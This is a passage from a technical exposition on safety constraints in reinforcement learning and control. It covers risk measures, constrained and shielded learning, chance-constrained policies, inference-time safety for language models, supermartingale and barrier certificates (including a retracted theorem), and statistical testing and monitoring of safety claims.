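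The second and third cases have almost the same failure probability, but the nested measure, like a stage-wise limit, treats the concentrated risk as much worse.

The last two cases differ only in whether a warning light comes on before the failure. Once the light is on, the failure probability of 0.05 fills the whole 5% tail, so the nested risk is as high as for a certain failure. The light itself comes on with probability 0.05, which fills the tail again when the risk is calculated from the start. The nested risk is therefore 1 for a machine that fails once in 400 jobs. Under a limit of 0.2, the owner could make this machine pass by disconnecting the light. If the operator can stop the machine when the light comes on, the light is useful and the nested risk drops to zero. If she can't, the light raises the nested risk without changing the chance of failure, so a time-consistent measure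 can still give the owner a reason to remove information.

Nested measures are also harder to use. Iancu and colleagues point out that the manager has to specify a one-step measure for every future time, and that the result has no simple relation to her original measure. A single measure applied to the total is easier to set and explain, but it brings back the inconsistency. Iancu and colleagues look for consistent measures as close as possible to a given single measure, and show that computing how close the two are is NP-hard in general. Replacing the one-step measure with an expectation at some stages gives a consistent lower bound, while an upper bound requires a worst-case evaluation in the last stage.

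For a plan with no risk, the nested total and a single CVaR are both zero. Adding a warning light or splitting one step into several does not change this.

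## Applying the constraints to learned policies and language models

The methods so far assume that the designer knows the transition probabilities, or at least which transitions are possible. In reinforcement learning, she usually knows neither. The policy improves by trial and error, so the system learns of many dangers by running into them. If an operator estimated the failure risk of Medium by trial, she would lose about ten machines over 10,000 shifts, and her estimate would still have a standard error of about a third of its value.

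A safety requirement can therefore apply only to the finished policy, or also to every trial during training. Applying it only to the finished policy is enough if training takes place in a simulator, where a crash harms nobody. A robot that learns among people must also meet it during training. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) list meeting the constraints both during and after training as one of the field's unsolved problems. They add that work based on classical control makes strong assumptions, such as partial knowledge of the system or a safe policy to start from.

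### A penalty adjusted during training

The most common methods limit the expected total safety cost to d. They look for a solution of

min over policies, max over λ ≥ 0, of { E(task cost) + λ (E(safety cost) − d) }

If a policy's expected safety cost is above d, increasing λ makes the objective arbitrarily bad. If it is below d, the maximum over λ is at λ = 0, which leaves only the task term. An exact solution therefore meets the limit whenever some policy can. In practice, the algorithm improves the policy slightly for the current λ, then raises λ if the average safety cost of recent runs is above d and lowers it if the average is below d. This resembles the earlier bisection search, except that every figure comes from sampled runs.

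The result covers only the average cost of the finished policy. The learner can exceed the limit during training while λ is still too low, and a neural network may converge to a policy that is not optimal for its λ. In that case, the designer has only an average cost measured in test runs.

Constrained policy optimisation, a 2017 method by Achiam and colleagues, also controls the steps in between by limiting how much each update may change the policy. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, restate its guarantee. If an update aims at a discounted total risk of r, the risk of the new policy is at most

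r + √(2κ) γη / (1 − γ)²

Here κ is the largest permitted change in the policy, γ is the discount factor, and η is the new policy's highest one-step risk from any safe state. With κ = 0.01 and η = 0.01, the second term is 0.13 for γ = 0.9 but 14 for γ = 0.99, which is too large to be a useful limit on risk. Reducing it to 0.01 for γ = 0.99 would require lowering κ to about five billionths, and learning would almost stop. The bound also assumes that the risks are known exactly, but the algorithm has only estimates.

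Sootla and colleagues raise a different objection, that the policy in these methods usually takes the current state as input but not the safety cost the run has already accumulated. This may not matter much when the limit applies to the average over all runs, because in a finite model with a single discount factor, a policy that depends only on the state can be optimal. But a driver who has to keep every trip within a limit needs to know how much of the limit is left.

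### Putting the remaining allowance into the state

Sauté RL, short for "safety augmented", adds the remaining allowance z to the state. It starts at d, and each step changes it to

z′ = (z − safety cost) / γ

where γ is now the discount factor for safety costs. Dividing by γ lets the same update apply at every step. The task cost becomes infinite as soon as z falls below zero. If runs that exhaust the allowance had positive probability, the expected cost would be infinite, so any policy with a finite expected cost respects the limit with probability one.

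A learning algorithm cannot average infinite costs, so the method replaces infinity with a large number n. Sootla and colleagues prove that dynamic programming then works on the enlarged state and that some optimal policy depends only on the state and the allowance. They also prove that the optimal values approach those of the infinite-cost problem as n grows. The proof requires bounded, nonnegative costs, a closed and bounded set of actions, and transition probabilities that vary continuously.

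For any fixed n, however, the method puts only a finite penalty on violations. If exhausting the allowance were equivalent to losing 1,000 units of output, the best policy for the original machine would still run at Medium, because Slow becomes best only when the loss reaches about 2,000 units. The designer can't tell whether n is large enough without knowing the risks that the method was meant to learn.

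Sootla and colleagues note that Gaussian transitions satisfy their continuity assumption, but under Gaussian noise there may be no policy that respects the limit with probability one. Every policy then has infinite value in the infinite-cost problem, and the convergence result does not show how safe the policy for a given n will be. A neural network adds its own errors, which may be largest in states with little allowance left if training rarely reaches them. The learner also discovers the penalty only by incurring it, so the method does not ensure safety during training. In the abstract, Sootla and colleagues claim only that the method "moves us closer" to almost-sure safety.

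The method changes the environment, not the learning algorithm, so a designer can easily combine it with almost any existing algorithm. If she also varies the starting allowance during training, she gets one policy that works for a range of limits.

### Blocking actions at run time

A third approach checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces any action outside a permitted set. Researchers often call this shielding, as Alshiekh and colleagues do in the title of a 2018 paper. If the permitted actions come from the safe kernel, shielding, unlike the other two approaches, provides the almost-sure guarantee from the first trial, regardless of the quality of the neural network that proposes the actions.

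The shield's guarantee assumes that the list of possible transitions is complete and that the system can determine its current state, or at least which states are possible. If a second neural network infers the state from camera images, the shield is only as reliable as that network. Learning the list by trial brings back the original problem, because trying every combination of position and push for the cart includes pushing it outwards at position 9.

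A shield also limits what the learner can find out. An operator whose shield permits only Slow never observes how much Medium would produce, so she cannot judge how much output she loses by keeping the guarantee. When the tolerance is positive, there is no fixed list of permitted actions, so a designer who accepts some risk needs another method.

### Learning under a limit on violation probability

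One such method trains the controller on a stricter requirement than the real one. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) shrinks the safe set by margins called backoffs. For example, the designer might train the cart to stay between 2 and 8 so that it rarely leaves 1 to 9. The algorithm searches for the smallest backoffs that let the policy meet the joint limit with the probability and confidence level the user chooses.

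Shen and colleagues study whether the policy should randomise. They require that, from every safe state, the system remain safe for the next T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. Because this tolerance resets in every safe state, the probability of a violation over a long run can be far above δ.

They prove that some optimal policy chooses between at most two actions in each state by flipping a biased coin. The actions and the bias can vary by state. The proof assumes that rewards and dynamics are continuous, that the set of actions is closed and bounded, and that a run has probability zero of just touching the boundary of the safe set. Two actions suffice for the same reason that two policies sufficed in the earlier mixtures.

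In the main example, a point has to travel from (0, 0) to (15, 15) past several dangerous regions while random disturbances alter its movements. The reward is higher the closer the point stays to the goal. In 1,000 simulations, the point entered a dangerous region 17% of the time under both policies.

| Policy | Violation rate | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 17% | 0.87 |
| Flipping-based | 17% | 1.83 |

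The short route between the regions has a risk of about 22%, so a deterministic policy with a risk limit of 17% has to go around. The flipping-based policy sometimes takes the short route and otherwise makes a wider detour than the deterministic policy. The flipping-based policy loses its advantage once the risk limit reaches about 22%, because the deterministic policy can then take the short route every time.

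The version for neural networks is simpler than the theory. It trains several policies at different limits, then uses a linear program to pick two of them and a single probability, the same in all states, for choosing between them. The published procedure draws a random number at every step to decide which of the two policies acts. This seems risky, because the averages in the linear program are exact only if one draw decides the whole run. Suppose one policy passes a pillar on the left and the other on the right. Each policy is safe on its own, but a robot that switches between them at every step may drive into the pillar.

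In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, Shen and colleagues limited the expected safety cost instead of the violation probability. Combining two policies raised the reward at the same expected cost, but only over ranges where the original algorithm's reward curved upwards as the cost limit rose. The results also varied more between training runs. They list as limitations that the method requires training several policies and that the coin's probability is fixed.

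They also give a bound on how much data is needed for the result to be safe. Suppose the designer estimates the risk from N samples and trains to a limit that is lower than the real target by a margin m. If her other settings are suitable, the policy is safe with probability above

1 − exp(−2N m² (1 − γ)²)

With m = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, reaching a probability of 95% takes about 150 million samples. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves that suitable settings exist but does not show how to find them.

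### Certificates that cover every policy at once

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, reduce the need for data by using the same samples to check every policy. Their constraint, in a paper from September 2026, limits the probability that the discounted safety cost of a run exceeds d. The method has five steps:

1. Sample every combination of state and action n times.
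2. For each combination, find all transition probabilities that are reasonably consistent with the sample.
3. Add the remaining allowance to the state. Round the allowance down and the costs up, so that rounding can only overstate the risk.
4. Calculate a policy's violation probability backwards from the end, using at each step the consistent probabilities that make a violation most likely. The result is the policy's certificate.
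5. Among the policies whose certificate is below the tolerance by a small margin, choose the one with the highest estimated reward. If there are none, return no policy.

The second step allows for outcomes that never appeared in the sample. In one of their experiments, an unseen outcome may still have a probability of about 0.02 after 1,000 samples and about 0.00003 after a million. This precaution would have protected the engineer who never saw the cart's large disturbances. But the probability allowed for an unseen outcome never reaches zero, so the method can't certify an almost-sure guarantee unless the designer rules out dangerous outcomes on other grounds.

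With high probability over the samples, the returned policy meets the original limit. Its expected reward is within about ε of the best policy that meets the rounded limit with a margin of ρ. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed is

states × actions × [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ]

Lu and Yi prove that no method can succeed with substantially fewer samples in the worst case. They assume that the learner can sample any action in any state, which usually requires a simulator, and that each action has a limited number of possible outcomes. They also assume a solver that finds the best certified policy, but do not claim that it would be fast.

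Their first test has eight decision states, each with a safe and a risky action. The safe action leads to a bad state with probability 0.002, and the risky one with a probability between 0.014 and 0.040. The tolerance is 0.13. For comparison, they limit the expected cost to 0.065, which by Markov's inequality is enough to meet the same tolerance. The table shows how many of 150 trials returned a policy.

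| Samples per state and action | Certificate | Expected-cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 30 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 150 | 111 |
| 10,000 | 150 | 150 |

Every policy that either method returned met the true limit. With eight million samples per combination, the certificate's policies earned 4.40 on average, almost exactly the best possible, while those under the expected-cost limit earned 3.91. In this test, discounting reduces the cost of reaching the bad state after step 13 below the threshold of 0.5, so these failures do not count as violations.

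A second algorithm learns from whole runs without estimating the transition probabilities. It accepts a policy only if the policy passes a check on fresh runs. After 168 million training runs in the same test, the selected policy had a true violation probability of 0.1260 and a reward of 4.30. The check's estimate of that probability was 0.1262, or 0.1279 with the margin for error added, just within the tolerance. The theory behind this algorithm does not guarantee that it will find a policy close to the best one, or that any policy will pass the check.

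Lu and Yi also simulated a battery in a small power grid, limiting the probability of excessive line overloads to 0.15. With 5,000 samples for each of 880 combinations of state and action, their method found the best of 145 candidate policies in all 60 trials. The expected-cost method returned no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer. Given the true probabilities, though, its best mixture of policies earned only 0.2% less than the best policy under the probability limit. The gain from the more exact constraint was 13% in the first test, so it depends heavily on the problem. Neither test used a neural network.

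### Safety costs in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The transitions are therefore fully known, unlike in most learning problems. The safety cost is uncertain, because someone has to decide how harmful a piece of text is.

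Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that a model of human preferences rates highly. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2023, added the expected-cost constraint to RLHF. It retrains the language model with a multiplier on a learned safety cost, so it limits only the average cost of the answers.

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues instead set a limit for every answer in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. Their method, InferenceGuard, applies the idea of Sauté RL while the model is writing and leaves the model itself unchanged. In the main experiments, it works as follows:

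1. The language model writes 128 possible continuations of 32 tokens each.
2. A cost model scores their harm, and the algorithm subtracts each score from the remaining allowance, which starts at 10.
3. Continuations that have used up the allowance receive a large penalty. If none is safe, the algorithm samples a second time and excludes tokens that failed continuations used in the same positions.
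4. The algorithm keeps the best quarter and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

One version adds a critic, a neural network with about 0.7 billion parameters. It uses the language model's internal state to predict whether the finished answer will stay within the allowance and how helpful it will be.

Ji and colleagues tested Alpaca-7B, which has no special safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which does. Both models have seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, whose 3,400 test examples include many requests for harmful advice. An answer counts as safe if its total cost is at most 10, and a separate reward model scores helpfulness. The table compares InferenceGuard with two versions of beam search, which also keeps the best of many continuations. One version uses a fixed multiplier on the safety cost, and the other tracks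 the allowance.

| Model and method | Safe answers | Average safety cost | Average reward | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, no guidance | 29.5% | 1.33 | 6.15 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca, beam search with multiplier | 52.4% | −1.28 | 6.69 | 60 |
| Alpaca, beam search with allowance | 61.8% | 0.55 | 8.69 | 82 |
| Alpaca, InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | −1.01 | 6.81 | 71 |
| Beaver, no guidance | 75.9% | −2.89 | 5.83 | 1.2 |
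| Beaver, beam search with multiplier | 87.4% | −4.21 | 8.63 | 64 |
| Beaver, beam search with allowance | 97.4% | −2.94 | 10.31 | 39 |
| Beaver, InferenceGuard with critic | 100% | −2.94 | 10.27 | 39 |

The multiplier gives the lowest average safety cost for both models in this table, yet almost half of the answers it produces with Alpaca exceed the limit. A method can satisfy a constraint on expected cost even when many individual runs exceed the limit. The comparison somewhat disadvantages multipliers, because the experiment fixed the multiplier at 5 instead of adjusting it until enough answers were safe. However, in a related method that picks the best of 500 complete answers, doubling the multiplier to 10 raised the share of safe answers only from 52% to 54%.

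Beaver is almost as helpful with InferenceGuard as with the better beam search. Alpaca's reward falls from 8.69 to 6.81, but stays above that of the unguided model. The loss of speed is larger, with an answer taking about 65 times as long as without guidance for Alpaca and 33 times as long for Beaver.

A high safety rate can also come from answers with very little content. When the cost model guided ARGS, a method that chooses one token at a time, 98.4% of its answers with Beaver were safe. But their average reward was 0.01, and the published examples are short and barely grammatical.

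### What "almost surely" means with a learned scorer

The theorem behind InferenceGuard uses the same argument as the one for Sauté RL, with an infinite penalty for exhausting the allowance. With InferenceGuard, 9% of Alpaca's answers still exceeded the limit. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes an exact optimum, while the algorithm searches a limited number of continuations with a finite penalty. If the second round of sampling also finds nothing safe, the algorithm continues with the unsafe candidates. The critic also accepts a partial answer when it estimates the chance of a safe ending at just over one half.

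Ji and colleagues describe their guarantee as a probability "approaching one", which is weaker than a probability of one. They acknowledge that their analysis doesn't establish how many samples the search needs to find a safe answer. A designer could close much of this gap by returning a fixed refusal whenever the finished answer exceeds the limit. If the cost model rates the refusal as safe, every answer would stay within the limit, and a refusal would replace about one in eleven of Alpaca's answers.

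The theorem also assumes that safety costs are never negative, so the allowance cannot increase. But most of the average costs in the table are negative, so either the table shows a different score from the one subtracted from the allowance, or the assumption does not hold in this experiment.

Even a perfect search would guarantee only that the cost model's total stays at or below 10. The experiment used the same cost model to guide the search and to judge the results, so Beaver's 100% does not show that people would find every answer harmless. Searching can make this problem worse. Suppose the cost model wrongly passes 2% of harmful texts, and its errors are independent. If all 128 continuations are harmful, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 92%. The algorithm then selects from those that pass.

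To guarantee that the output is never harmful, the designer would need to know that the cost model never passes a harmful text. If she knows only that it rarely does, she can only limit the probability of a violation. She has to estimate that probability on the texts the search selects, because the cost model may make more errors on them than on ordinary text. She could use a second cost model or human judges for this, as long as the search has not used them.

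Ji and colleagues say that their method leaves some risks, such as adversarial manipulation and biases in the answers. They have also not established whether the guarantee holds against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety measures.

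## Checking that a claimed guarantee holds

A regulator or customer who reads that a controller is "safe with probability one" usually did not derive the guarantee, and has to decide how far to believe it. Some of Alpaca's answers exceeded the limit despite InferenceGuard's theorem. A claimed guarantee can have errors in its proof, its tests or its model of the world.

### Certificates that a reader can check

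If the model is small and finite, the reader can simply run the safe-kernel algorithm or the backward calculation again. For larger systems, many proofs use a supermartingale certificate. A supermartingale is a random quantity that never rises on average: given everything that has happened so far, its expected next value is at most its current value. The certificate is a function V of the state with these properties:

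1. V is at least 0 in every state.
2. V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
3. From every safe state, the expected value of V at the next step is at most its current value.

The probability that the system ever becomes unsafe is then at most V(s₀), the value in the starting state. Ghanbarpour, Berger and Sankaranarayanan use closely related conditions for continuous-time systems in *Controlled Supermartingale Functions for Stochastic Differential Equations*. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* that the method is appealing because the reader checks one step at a time but the conclusion covers the whole run.

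The bound follows from an inequality that Ville published in 1939. For a supermartingale M that is never negative, and any λ above zero,

P(M ever reaches λ) ≤ M₀ / λ

To prove this, we freeze M when it first reaches λ. The frozen quantity still never rises on average, so its expected value after n steps is at most M₀. It is at least λ in the runs that have reached λ and at least 0 in the others, so its expected value is also at least λ times the probability of reaching λ by then. Dividing by λ gives the inequality for n steps, and because the bound doesn't depend on n, it holds forever. For the certificate, M is the value of V, frozen at the first violation, and λ is 1. The risk budget described earlier works for the same reason.

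Suppose a robot walks along a ledge. At each step, its distance from the edge grows by one with probability 0.75 and shrinks by one with probability 0.25, and it falls if the distance reaches zero. Let V(x) = (1/3)ˣ, which is 1 at the edge and positive elsewhere. Its expected next value is

0.75 × (1/3)ˣ⁺¹ + 0.25 × (1/3)ˣ⁻¹ = (0.25 + 0.75) × (1/3)ˣ = V(x)

A robot that starts five steps from the edge therefore falls with probability at most (1/3)⁵, or 0.0041, however long it walks. This bound is exact. The function (1/2)ˣ also passes all three checks, but it gives a bound of 0.031. A valid certificate gives an upper bound on the risk, which can be well above the true value.

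If the system is certain to fail eventually, as it often is under unbounded noise, every such certificate has to start at 1 or more and proves nothing. The remedy is to let V rise by up to β per step on average and to fix a horizon of N steps. The quantity V(sₜ) + β(N − t) then never rises on average, because the second term falls by β at each step. It is also at least 1 at a violation, so

P(unsafe within N steps) ≤ V(s₀) + βN

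For the three-speed machine at Medium, V can be 1 in "failed" and 0 otherwise. It rises by 0.001 per shift on average, so the bound on the probability of failure within ten shifts is 0.01, close to the exact 0.00996. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) traces this method to work by Kushner in 1967 and by Steinhardt and Tedrake in 2012.

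### A published theorem that turned out to be false

Control engineers often use a barrier function h to measure the safety margin. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. A system without noise that starts inside the safe set stays there if its controls keep the rate of change of h at or above −h, because the margin then shrinks no faster than e⁻ᵗ and never reaches zero. Engineers call this kind of h a zeroing barrier function to distinguish it from a reciprocal one, which grows to infinity at the boundary.

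Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, extended both kinds of barrier function to systems with continuous random noise. For the zeroing kind, he required the average rate of change of h to be at least −h, and claimed that the system then stays safe forever with probability one.

Three years later, Clark co-wrote the correction, *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023), which tests the theorem on Brownian motion, a continuous random movement whose change over a time t is Gaussian with mean zero and variance t. The safe set is x ≥ 0, and h(x) = x. The average rate of change of h is zero, which is above −x for every positive x, so the theorem's condition holds. But nothing steers this system. If it starts at 1, it crosses zero with probability 0.32 by time 1 and 0.92 by time 100, and it is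 certain to cross eventually.

The proof failed because of an induction over time. It picked a level of h, divided time into intervals at the moments when h crossed that level, and showed that a bound on h carried over from each interval to the next. It concluded that the bound held at all times, which follows only if the intervals cover all of time. Brownian motion crosses a level infinitely often in any interval after reaching it, however short, so all the crossing times coincide and the induction never gets past the first one.

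So and colleagues list five later papers that used the false guarantee. A reader could have found the problem by testing the theorem on the simplest system that meets its conditions, without locating the gap in the proof.

### What survived

Clark's proof for reciprocal barrier functions used the same induction. So and colleagues could not repair that argument or find a counterexample, but they proved the result in a different way. The idea is fairly simple when the safety margin h has a maximum. Let B be the reciprocal function, for instance 1/h, and suppose it rises by at most b per unit of time on average. By the argument for certificates with an allowed rise, B reaches a level K by time T with probability at most (B₀ + bT)/K. The system can leave the safe set only if B passes every level K, and this bound goes to zero as K grows, so the probability of leaving by time T is zero.

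This guarantee requires very strong controls. Wang, Meng and colleagues, in *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions*, give the example of a system that has to stay below 1 and tends to drift upwards. Without noise, a control of about −1 is enough near the boundary. With noise of standard deviation σ per unit of time, the condition becomes

u ≤ h³ − x − σ²/h, where h = 1 − x

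For σ = 1, the control has to be about −101 at a distance of 0.01 from the boundary and about −1,001 at a distance of 0.001. No real motor can supply a control that keeps growing like this as the distance shrinks. Even unlimited force is not enough by itself, according to So and colleagues. If the noise is constant and the push away from the boundary grows only like 1/√h, the system still reaches the boundary with positive probability.

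Zeroing functions still give a guarantee for a limited time. If a zeroing function h never exceeds c and its average rate of change is at least −kh, the probability of staying safe until time T is at least (h₀/c)e^(−kT). Wang and colleagues print this formula with c in place of k in the exponent, which cannot be right because measuring h in different units changes c but not the system. For Brownian motion that starts midway between walls at −π/2 and π/2, the function h = cos x works with k = 1/2. For T = 10, the correct bound is 0.0067 and the true probability is 0.0086. If h is divided by ten, the printed formula gives a lower bound of 0.37, which exceeds the true probability.

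*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) separates claims of almost-sure safety from probabilistic claims. It gives sufficient conditions for almost-sure safety and uses a separate barrier function to calculate a probability.

### Results for systems that move in steps

Most learned policies and digital controllers act at discrete time steps, where Clark's proof would not apply anyway. The table lists what can be proved from different conditions on h, assuming that h never exceeds a maximum B. The last column covers 100 steps from a starting margin of 0.99B.

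| Condition in every safe state | Bound on violation within K steps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| h(next) ≥ αh for every possible disturbance | 0 | 0 |
| average of h(next) ≥ h | 1 − h₀/B | 0.01 |
| average of h(next) ≥ αh, with α = 0.999 | 1 − αᴷh₀/B | 0.104 |
| h(next) ≥ αh with probability at least 1 − δ, with δ = 0.0001 | 1 − (1 − δ)ᴷ | 0.00995 |

Only the condition that must hold for every possible disturbance gives an almost-sure guarantee. The conditions on averages rely on Ville's inequality, and *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* derives the version with α. The last row comes from *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*.

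Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds*, tighten such bounds by applying a curved function to h before taking the average. They also cover unbounded safe sets, such as all the space around an obstacle, where h may have no maximum. *Refined Barrier Conditions* derives upper limits on the probability of staying safe, which can refute a claimed guarantee. If a system stays safe with probability at most 0.98, any claimed proof that it stays safe with probability 0.99 is invalid.

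Almost-sure proofs in discrete time still need a set that the system never leaves. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, include this condition in certificates for tasks such as visiting a charging station again and again. For safety alone, the set is sufficient, and it must lie inside the safe kernel. The certificate's function proves that the system also completes its task. Abate and colleagues show that if a policy meets such a requirement almost surely, its expected discounted reward yields a certificate, given suitable rewards and some further conditions. This could make certificates a by-product of reinforcement learning. The experiments calculated the values exactly in a small grid world, so a designer with a neural network's estimate would still have to check every condition.

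### How many test runs a claim needs

A tester can also ignore the proof and run the system. If the true violation probability is p, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 0.01, she needs 299 runs without a violation, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. The number of runs needed at this confidence level is roughly three divided by the probability she wants to rule out, so showing that p is below one in a million takes about 3 million.

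Aviation limits each failure condition to one catastrophe per billion flight hours. Confirming from flight records that a single condition meets this limit would take about 3 billion hours without such a catastrophe, or 60 years for a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year.

The 95% is how often the test would fail a system with a violation probability of exactly 0.01. Such a system would pass the other 5% of the time, so a company that tested twenty of them should expect one to pass. The tester also has to fix the number of runs in advance. A test planned for 473 runs can allow one violation and give the same confidence. But if she plans for 299 runs and extends the test to 473 only after seeing a violation, a system with a violation probability of 0.01 passes 7.6% of the time.

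The test runs have to resemble real use and be independent of one another. Three hundred drives on the same dry afternoon provide little evidence about driving on ice. Tests in a simulator can reveal mistakes in the proof or the software, but not mistakes in the model, because the simulator relies on the same model.

No number of runs can establish a probability of zero. A system that fails once in a billion runs would complete 3 million runs without a violation 99.7% of the time. Tests are much better at refuting an almost-sure claim, since a single violation shows that the proof, the software or the model is wrong.

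A tester can save runs by concentrating on dangerous conditions. Suppose a drone can crash only in a severe gust, and one flight in a thousand meets one. About 3,000 flights in severe gusts without a crash show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in a thousand such flights crashes. The overall risk is then below one in a million, which would take about 3 million ordinary flights to show directly. But the one-in-a-million figure assumes that severe gusts are that rare and that nothing else can cause a crash, so most of the support for it comes from a model instead of test flights.

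### If the model may be wrong

A proof with no mistakes is still a proof about a model. If its assumptions hold with probability 0.999, the real violation probability satisfies

P(violation) ≤ P(assumptions fail) + P(violation and assumptions hold) ≤ 0.001 + 0

The almost-sure guarantee therefore ensures only that the real risk is at most 0.001. A competing design with a tolerance of 0.0001 and assumptions that hold with probability 0.9995 has a better bound of 0.0006.

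An almost-sure guarantee usually needs fewer assumptions than a claim about a positive tolerance, because the safe kernel depends only on which transitions are possible, while the tolerance claim also depends on their probabilities. The figure of 0.001 is only an upper limit, because a failed assumption does not always lead to harm.

Errors in the model can affect many systems at once. If an assumption has an independent 0.1% chance of being false in each of 1,000 runs, and a false assumption always causes a violation, one run violates the constraint on average. If the assumption is instead either true for all the runs or false for all of them, the average is still one, but there is a 0.1% chance that every run violates the constraint. A manufacturer who sells the same controller to a thousand customers faces the second situation.

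### Monitoring the certificate during operation

Giacobbe and colleagues check the model after the system has gone into service. Their monitor watches a single run and bets, with imaginary money, that the certificate will rise more than the proof allows. It starts with a wealth of 1, and at each step the wealth becomes

wealth × (1 + stake × score)

The monitor must choose a stake between 0 and 1 in advance. The score is positive if the certificate rose by more than the allowed amount, and is scaled so that it never falls below −1. As long as the proof's condition on averages holds, the wealth never rises on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 0.01, so a monitor that raises the alarm at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Unlike the tester with her 299 runs, the monitor can look at the result after every step.

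In their example, a robot moves towards a target in small steps and slips backwards a quarter of the time. A slip scores 0.75 and a forward step scores −0.25. If the robot actually slips half the time, a monitor that always bets its whole wealth typically reaches a wealth of 100 after about 34 steps. If the robot slips 26% of the time, even the best stake takes about 17,000 steps.

An alarm shows that the certificate no longer applies, but the system may still be safe. For example, a robot that slips 30% of the time still gets closer to its target on average. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety, because Giacobbe and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms but show only by experiment that the monitor detects real problems. The method suits systems whose certificate value changes a lot before anything goes wrong, but the three-speed machine may show no sign of a higher failure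 risk until it breaks down.

### Guarantees that cover a set of models

The designer can also allow for error in advance. A robust constraint has to hold for every model in a set:

P(violation) ≤ δ under every model in the set

For the robot on the ledge, suppose the designer knows only that the probability of a step towards the edge is at most 0.3. The function (3/7)ˣ is a certificate for every probability up to that limit, even if the probability changes from step to step. The table shows the effect of the upper limit.

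| Highest probability of a step towards the edge | Worst-case risk from five steps away | Starting distance needed for a tolerance of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0041 | 5 |
| 0.30 | 0.0145 | 6 |
| 0.40 | 0.132 | 12 |
| 0.50 | 1 | none is enough |

*Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) gives algorithms that automate such proofs for systems with continuous states. The algorithms can also divide the possible parameter values into those for which a requirement holds, those for which it fails, and those the method leaves undecided. The designer can then see how far off her estimates can be before the guarantee is lost.

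A reader of a claimed guarantee should check whether it allows the policy to depend on the unknown parameter, as one version of the problem does. Suppose a boat has to steer left in an east wind and right in a west wind. Each wind has a safe policy, so that version's requirement is met, but a captain who cannot tell which wind is blowing has no safe policy.

In a distributionally robust constraint, the set consists of probability distributions, usually those close to an estimate. A common choice is a Wasserstein ambiguity set, which contains every distribution that results from moving the estimated probability by at most a given average distance. Suppose a car stops exactly 10 cm short of a wall in every run of the model, and the permitted average distance is 0.1 cm. The worst distribution moves 1% of the probability the full 10 cm, so the car hits the wall with probability 0.01, and the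 almost-sure guarantee weakens to one with a tolerance of 0.01. If the set instead allowed each stopping point to move by at most 0.1 cm, the almost-sure guarantee would still hold.

*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* includes a condition that needs only the mean and variance of the next safety margin, so it covers every distribution with those values. Under this condition, keeping the violation probability at or below 0.01 over 1,000 steps requires the average next margin to exceed the required one by about 315 standard deviations. If the designer knew the margin was Gaussian, 4.3 standard deviations would be enough.

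### How the choice of models expresses an attitude to ambiguity

Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. People with the same evidence can respond to it differently, much as people with the same odds can have different attitudes to risk. Suppose the evidence makes it 90% likely that the robot steps towards the edge with probability 0.25 and 10% likely that it does so with probability 0.4. Three designers want a violation probability of at most 0.01:

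- One uses only the more likely value and starts the robot 5 steps from the edge.
- One averages the risk over both values and starts it 7 steps away.
- One requires the limit to hold for both values and starts it 12 steps away.

None of the designers has made a mistake in probability. The third is averse to ambiguity, because she treats the worse model as if it were certain. A robust constraint always treats each model in the set this way and ignores models outside it, so whoever chooses the set decides how much caution to apply.

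A cautious risk measure can already allow for error in the model. CVaR over the worst 5% of cases, for example, allows for outcomes being up to 20 times as likely as the model predicts. A designer who also adds an ambiguity set may therefore allow for the same error twice and unintentionally lose performance.

At zero tolerance, the second and third designers would agree. An average of violation probabilities is zero only if the probability is zero under every model that counts, so averaging and taking the worst case give the same result. They would still have to decide which models count. For instance, leaving out the cart's large disturbances treats a one-in-a-million probability as zero, while including them rules out every policy. Designers can use evidence to estimate how likely such a disturbance is, but not to determine whether that is likely enough to include.

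## Measuring and reducing what safety costs in performance

Every safeguard described so far can lower the reward. The loss is the best expected reward without the safety constraint minus the best expected reward with it. Over ten shifts, the operator of the original three-speed machine can expect at most 47.8 units without a constraint and 10 under an almost-sure guarantee, a loss of 37.8 units. With a joint tolerance of 0.01, the loss is about 17.9 units.

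The performance loss from a safety constraint is never negative, because a constraint can only remove policies. The loss does not include the harm that the constraint prevents, so a large loss does not by itself show that the constraint is too strict.

### The curve of reward against tolerance

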